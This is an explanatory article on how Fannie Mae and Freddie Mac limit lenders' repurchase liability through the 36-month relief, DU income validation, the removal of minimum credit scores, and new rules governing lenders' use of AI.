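The ability-to-repay rule protects borrowers, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac rely on their contracts with lenders to protect themselves. They changed how they enforce those contracts for loans sold from January 2013. Until then, they had mainly looked for breaches after a borrower defaulted. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates both enterprises, told them to review files sooner, generally 30 to 120 days after buying a loan. They would choose some files at random and use their own data tools to find others that looked suspicious.

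In return, once a borrower had made 36 monthly payments on time, the enterprises would no longer demand that the lender repurchase the loan over most underwriting errors. FHFA (2012) explained that three years gave the enterprises time to sample and analyze the loans, and that three years of payments would show that the borrower could repay. People in the industry had also suggested that period more often than any other.

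The enterprises later relaxed the test. Under Fannie Mae's *Enforcement Relief for Breaches of Certain Representations and Warranties* (2025), which covers loans it acquired from July 2014 onward, a borrower can fall 30 days behind twice in the 36 months, as long as they never fall 60 days behind and are less than 30 days late with the last of the 36 payments. A lender can also get relief much earlier if Fannie Mae reviews the whole file and finds the loan acceptable, even if the borrower has already missed payments.

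Relief spread quickly once the first loans were old enough to qualify. Freddie Mac's *Framework at Year 3* (2016) estimated that almost 170,000 loans, with more than $32 billion outstanding, would receive it in February 2016 alone.

The lender's promises did not change, and some remain enforceable for the life of the loan, including those covering clear title, compliance with the law, misrepresentation and inaccurate data. FHFA narrowed the last two in 2014, when it announced that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have to find a minimum number of affected loans before holding a lender responsible on either ground. After three years of payments, a single loan with a falsely stated income therefore poses less risk to the lender than a pattern of such loans.

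### One wrong income, four outcomes

Since 2016, a lender selling a loan to Fannie Mae has been able to get relief from responsibility for some facts about the borrower, starting on the day of the sale. The lender orders an electronic report on the borrower's income, job or bank accounts from an outside supplier, and DU compares the report with what the lender entered. If the two agree closely enough, DU issues a message, and Fannie Mae gives up its claims over errors in the report and over the lender's calculation of the validated income.

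Suppose our couple earns $4,000 a month, but the figure in DU is $5,200. DU approves the loan and Fannie Mae buys it. A year later the couple stops paying, and a reviewer discovers the error.

| How the error happened | Who bears the loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A processor misread the pay stubs, and DU had not validated the income | The lender | It promised that the data were accurate |
| The supplier's report wrongly showed $5,200, and DU validated it | Fannie Mae | It gave up its claims over errors in the report |
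| DU validated the same report, but pay stubs in the file showed $4,000 and nobody investigated | The lender | It ignored evidence that would have changed the figure |
| DU validated the same report, but the loan closed after the deadline in DU's message | The lender | It missed a condition for relief |

In the second row, the lender can make the loan based on a false income and owe Fannie Mae nothing for that error. Fannie Mae now takes responsibility for the accuracy of the income as well as for the judgment about the couple's credit.

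The relief covers only what DU has validated. If one of the couple has a second job that the report doesn't cover, the lender is still responsible for that income. Fannie Mae also offers an Income Calculator for some types of income that are hard to calculate. Fannie Mae accepts responsibility for the tool's arithmetic, but the lender must enter accurate information and can't use an income higher than the tool's result.

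Freddie Mac has its own automated income assessment, which it extended to rental income documented by tax returns or transcripts, according to its *LPA March 2026 Release Notes* (2026). Fannie Mae's *Representations and Warranties on Property Value* (2026) sets out relief on the house's value in two situations, one involving Collateral Underwriter, Fannie Mae's program for checking appraisals, and the other "value acceptance", in which Fannie Mae accepts a value for the house without a new appraisal.

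In November 2025, Fannie Mae extended relief to some debts that the lender didn't know about. If the couple took out a car loan a week before closing without telling the lender, Fannie Mae may now bear the resulting loss, provided DU issued a message granting this relief. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) excludes second mortgages and other debts secured by a home. The lender must still look for debts before closing and count the ones it finds.

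Relief from Fannie Mae does not protect a lender from claims by the borrower. The same announcement states that lenders must still comply with the ability-to-repay rule. If the couple had told the lender their true income and the lender had used a supplier's wrong figure, they might have a claim against the lender even though Fannie Mae had none.

### Does certainty make lenders careless?

FHFA argued that clearer limits on repurchase would give lenders confidence and improve access to mortgages. Goodman and Zhu similarly argued that fear of repurchase had made mortgages harder to get. A lender that knows which mistakes could force it to buy back a loan has less reason to turn away borrowers with unusual files.

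The objection is that a lender takes less care over losses that fall on someone else. Suppose an extra income check costs $40 a loan and finds one serious error in every 100 files. If one in ten of the loans with errors would otherwise default and cost $60,000, the check saves an average of $60 for each loan checked. A lender that bears the loss therefore gains $20 a loan by checking, but if DU has validated the income, Fannie Mae bears the loss and the lender saves $40 by not checking.

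That is a problem only if the validated figures are often wrong. If the supplier's reports contain one serious error in every 1,000 files, the same check saves $6 a loan, so it isn't worth $40 to anyone. The reports may well be more reliable than what they replaced. Many false income figures during the boom came from borrowers, brokers and loan officers, who all wanted the loan to close, while a payroll record comes from an employer with no stake in the loan.

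The rule about conflicting evidence is a better reason for concern. A lender loses its relief if it ignores a pay stub that contradicts the report, but not if it never collected the pay stub. Validation therefore gives lenders a reason not to collect more documents than DU requires. Fannie Mae has also reduced what a lender must do when it discovers a problem. Lenders recheck some borrowers' credit after closing, and if they find an undisclosed car loan that the new relief covers, they don't have to assess the mortgage again.

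The 36-month limit can also grant relief before a loan's problems appear. Under today's rules, a loan from January 2004 would have qualified for relief in early 2007, before falling house prices exposed many of the false incomes reported during the boom. A borrower who can't afford a loan may keep up the payments for three years by using savings or borrowing against a house that is rising in value. Reviewing files soon after loans are sold should catch some of these cases without waiting for a default, but the enterprises review only a sample.

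Repurchases are now rare, which could mean that lenders are making fewer mistakes or that the enterprises have given up the right to pursue them. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by comparing later default rates on loans with and without validated income among borrowers who looked equally risky when they applied.

### Minimum scores for people but not for software

Fannie Mae has also loosened the limits on which borrowers DU can approve. For new files from November 16, 2025, it dropped the minimum credit score of 620, the number Freddie Mac had used as a warning line in its 1995 letter. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) describes the replacement, a minimum standard based on DU's own analysis of the borrower's credit. Lenders must still order credit scores, but a low score alone no longer rules a borrower out.

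Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (2025). In March 2026, Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2026-3* (2026) also removed the minimum score for certain second homes and investment properties.

Human underwriters who assess a loan for Fannie Mae without DU must still apply a minimum credit score. Fannie Mae's *Selling Policy Communications* lists revised score requirements for these loans from February 22, 2027. If a borrower's score is below the manual minimum, an underwriter can't approve the loan for sale to Fannie Mae, even if they see good reasons to lend. DU can approve it, and when it does, Fannie Mae also takes responsibility for that judgment.

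Lenders can also choose which credit score to use. Fannie Mae let all its lenders use VantageScore 4.0, a competitor to the traditional FICO score, in September 2026 and extended it to manual underwriting in November. *Pulte's FHFA to ease credit data rule for Fannie, Freddie* (National Mortgage News, October 2026) reported that FHFA was also planning to loosen a requirement on credit data.

### Lenders that use AI

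Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now both set rules for lenders' own artificial intelligence. Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) describes its rules, which took effect on March 3, 2026, as a framework for developing, using and overseeing AI and machine learning. According to National Mortgage Professional's *August 6 Isn't The Finish Line* (2026), these rules make executives accountable. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* reports that Freddie Mac also requires lenders to indemnify it (cover its losses).

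Fannie Mae's rules followed on August 6, and it updated them on October 21. As issued in April, Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) requires a lender to do the following:

- Write policies for developing, using and maintaining AI, and for measuring and managing its risks.
- Name at least one "owner" to carry out the policies and review them every year.
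- Hold subcontractors and suppliers to standards at least as protective.
- Tell Fannie Mae on request what AI it uses, why and how, and with what safeguards.

The owner is responsible for the policies, not for each loan. The April letter requires lenders to comply with their existing contracts. It has no separate rule for AI errors in a loan file and doesn't require a person to approve every decision. If an AI program, even one bought from a supplier, misreads our couple's pay stubs and enters $5,200, the lender is liable just as it would be for a processor's mistake, unless one of Fannie Mae's forms of relief applies.

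Lenders can also use AI to interpret the rules. Since December 2025, Freddie Mac has let them load its guide into generative AI tools for internal use. Speaking about public AI tools in National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance*, Joe Sorbello of the software firm Lender Toolkit warned of "the risk of AI learning something wrong". A loan officer who gets a wrong answer about a guideline from an AI tool can't cite it as a ruling from Freddie Mac.

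The enterprises' own AI comes under separate guidance from their regulator, FHFA's *AB 2022-02* (2022), which covers how they should manage its risks.
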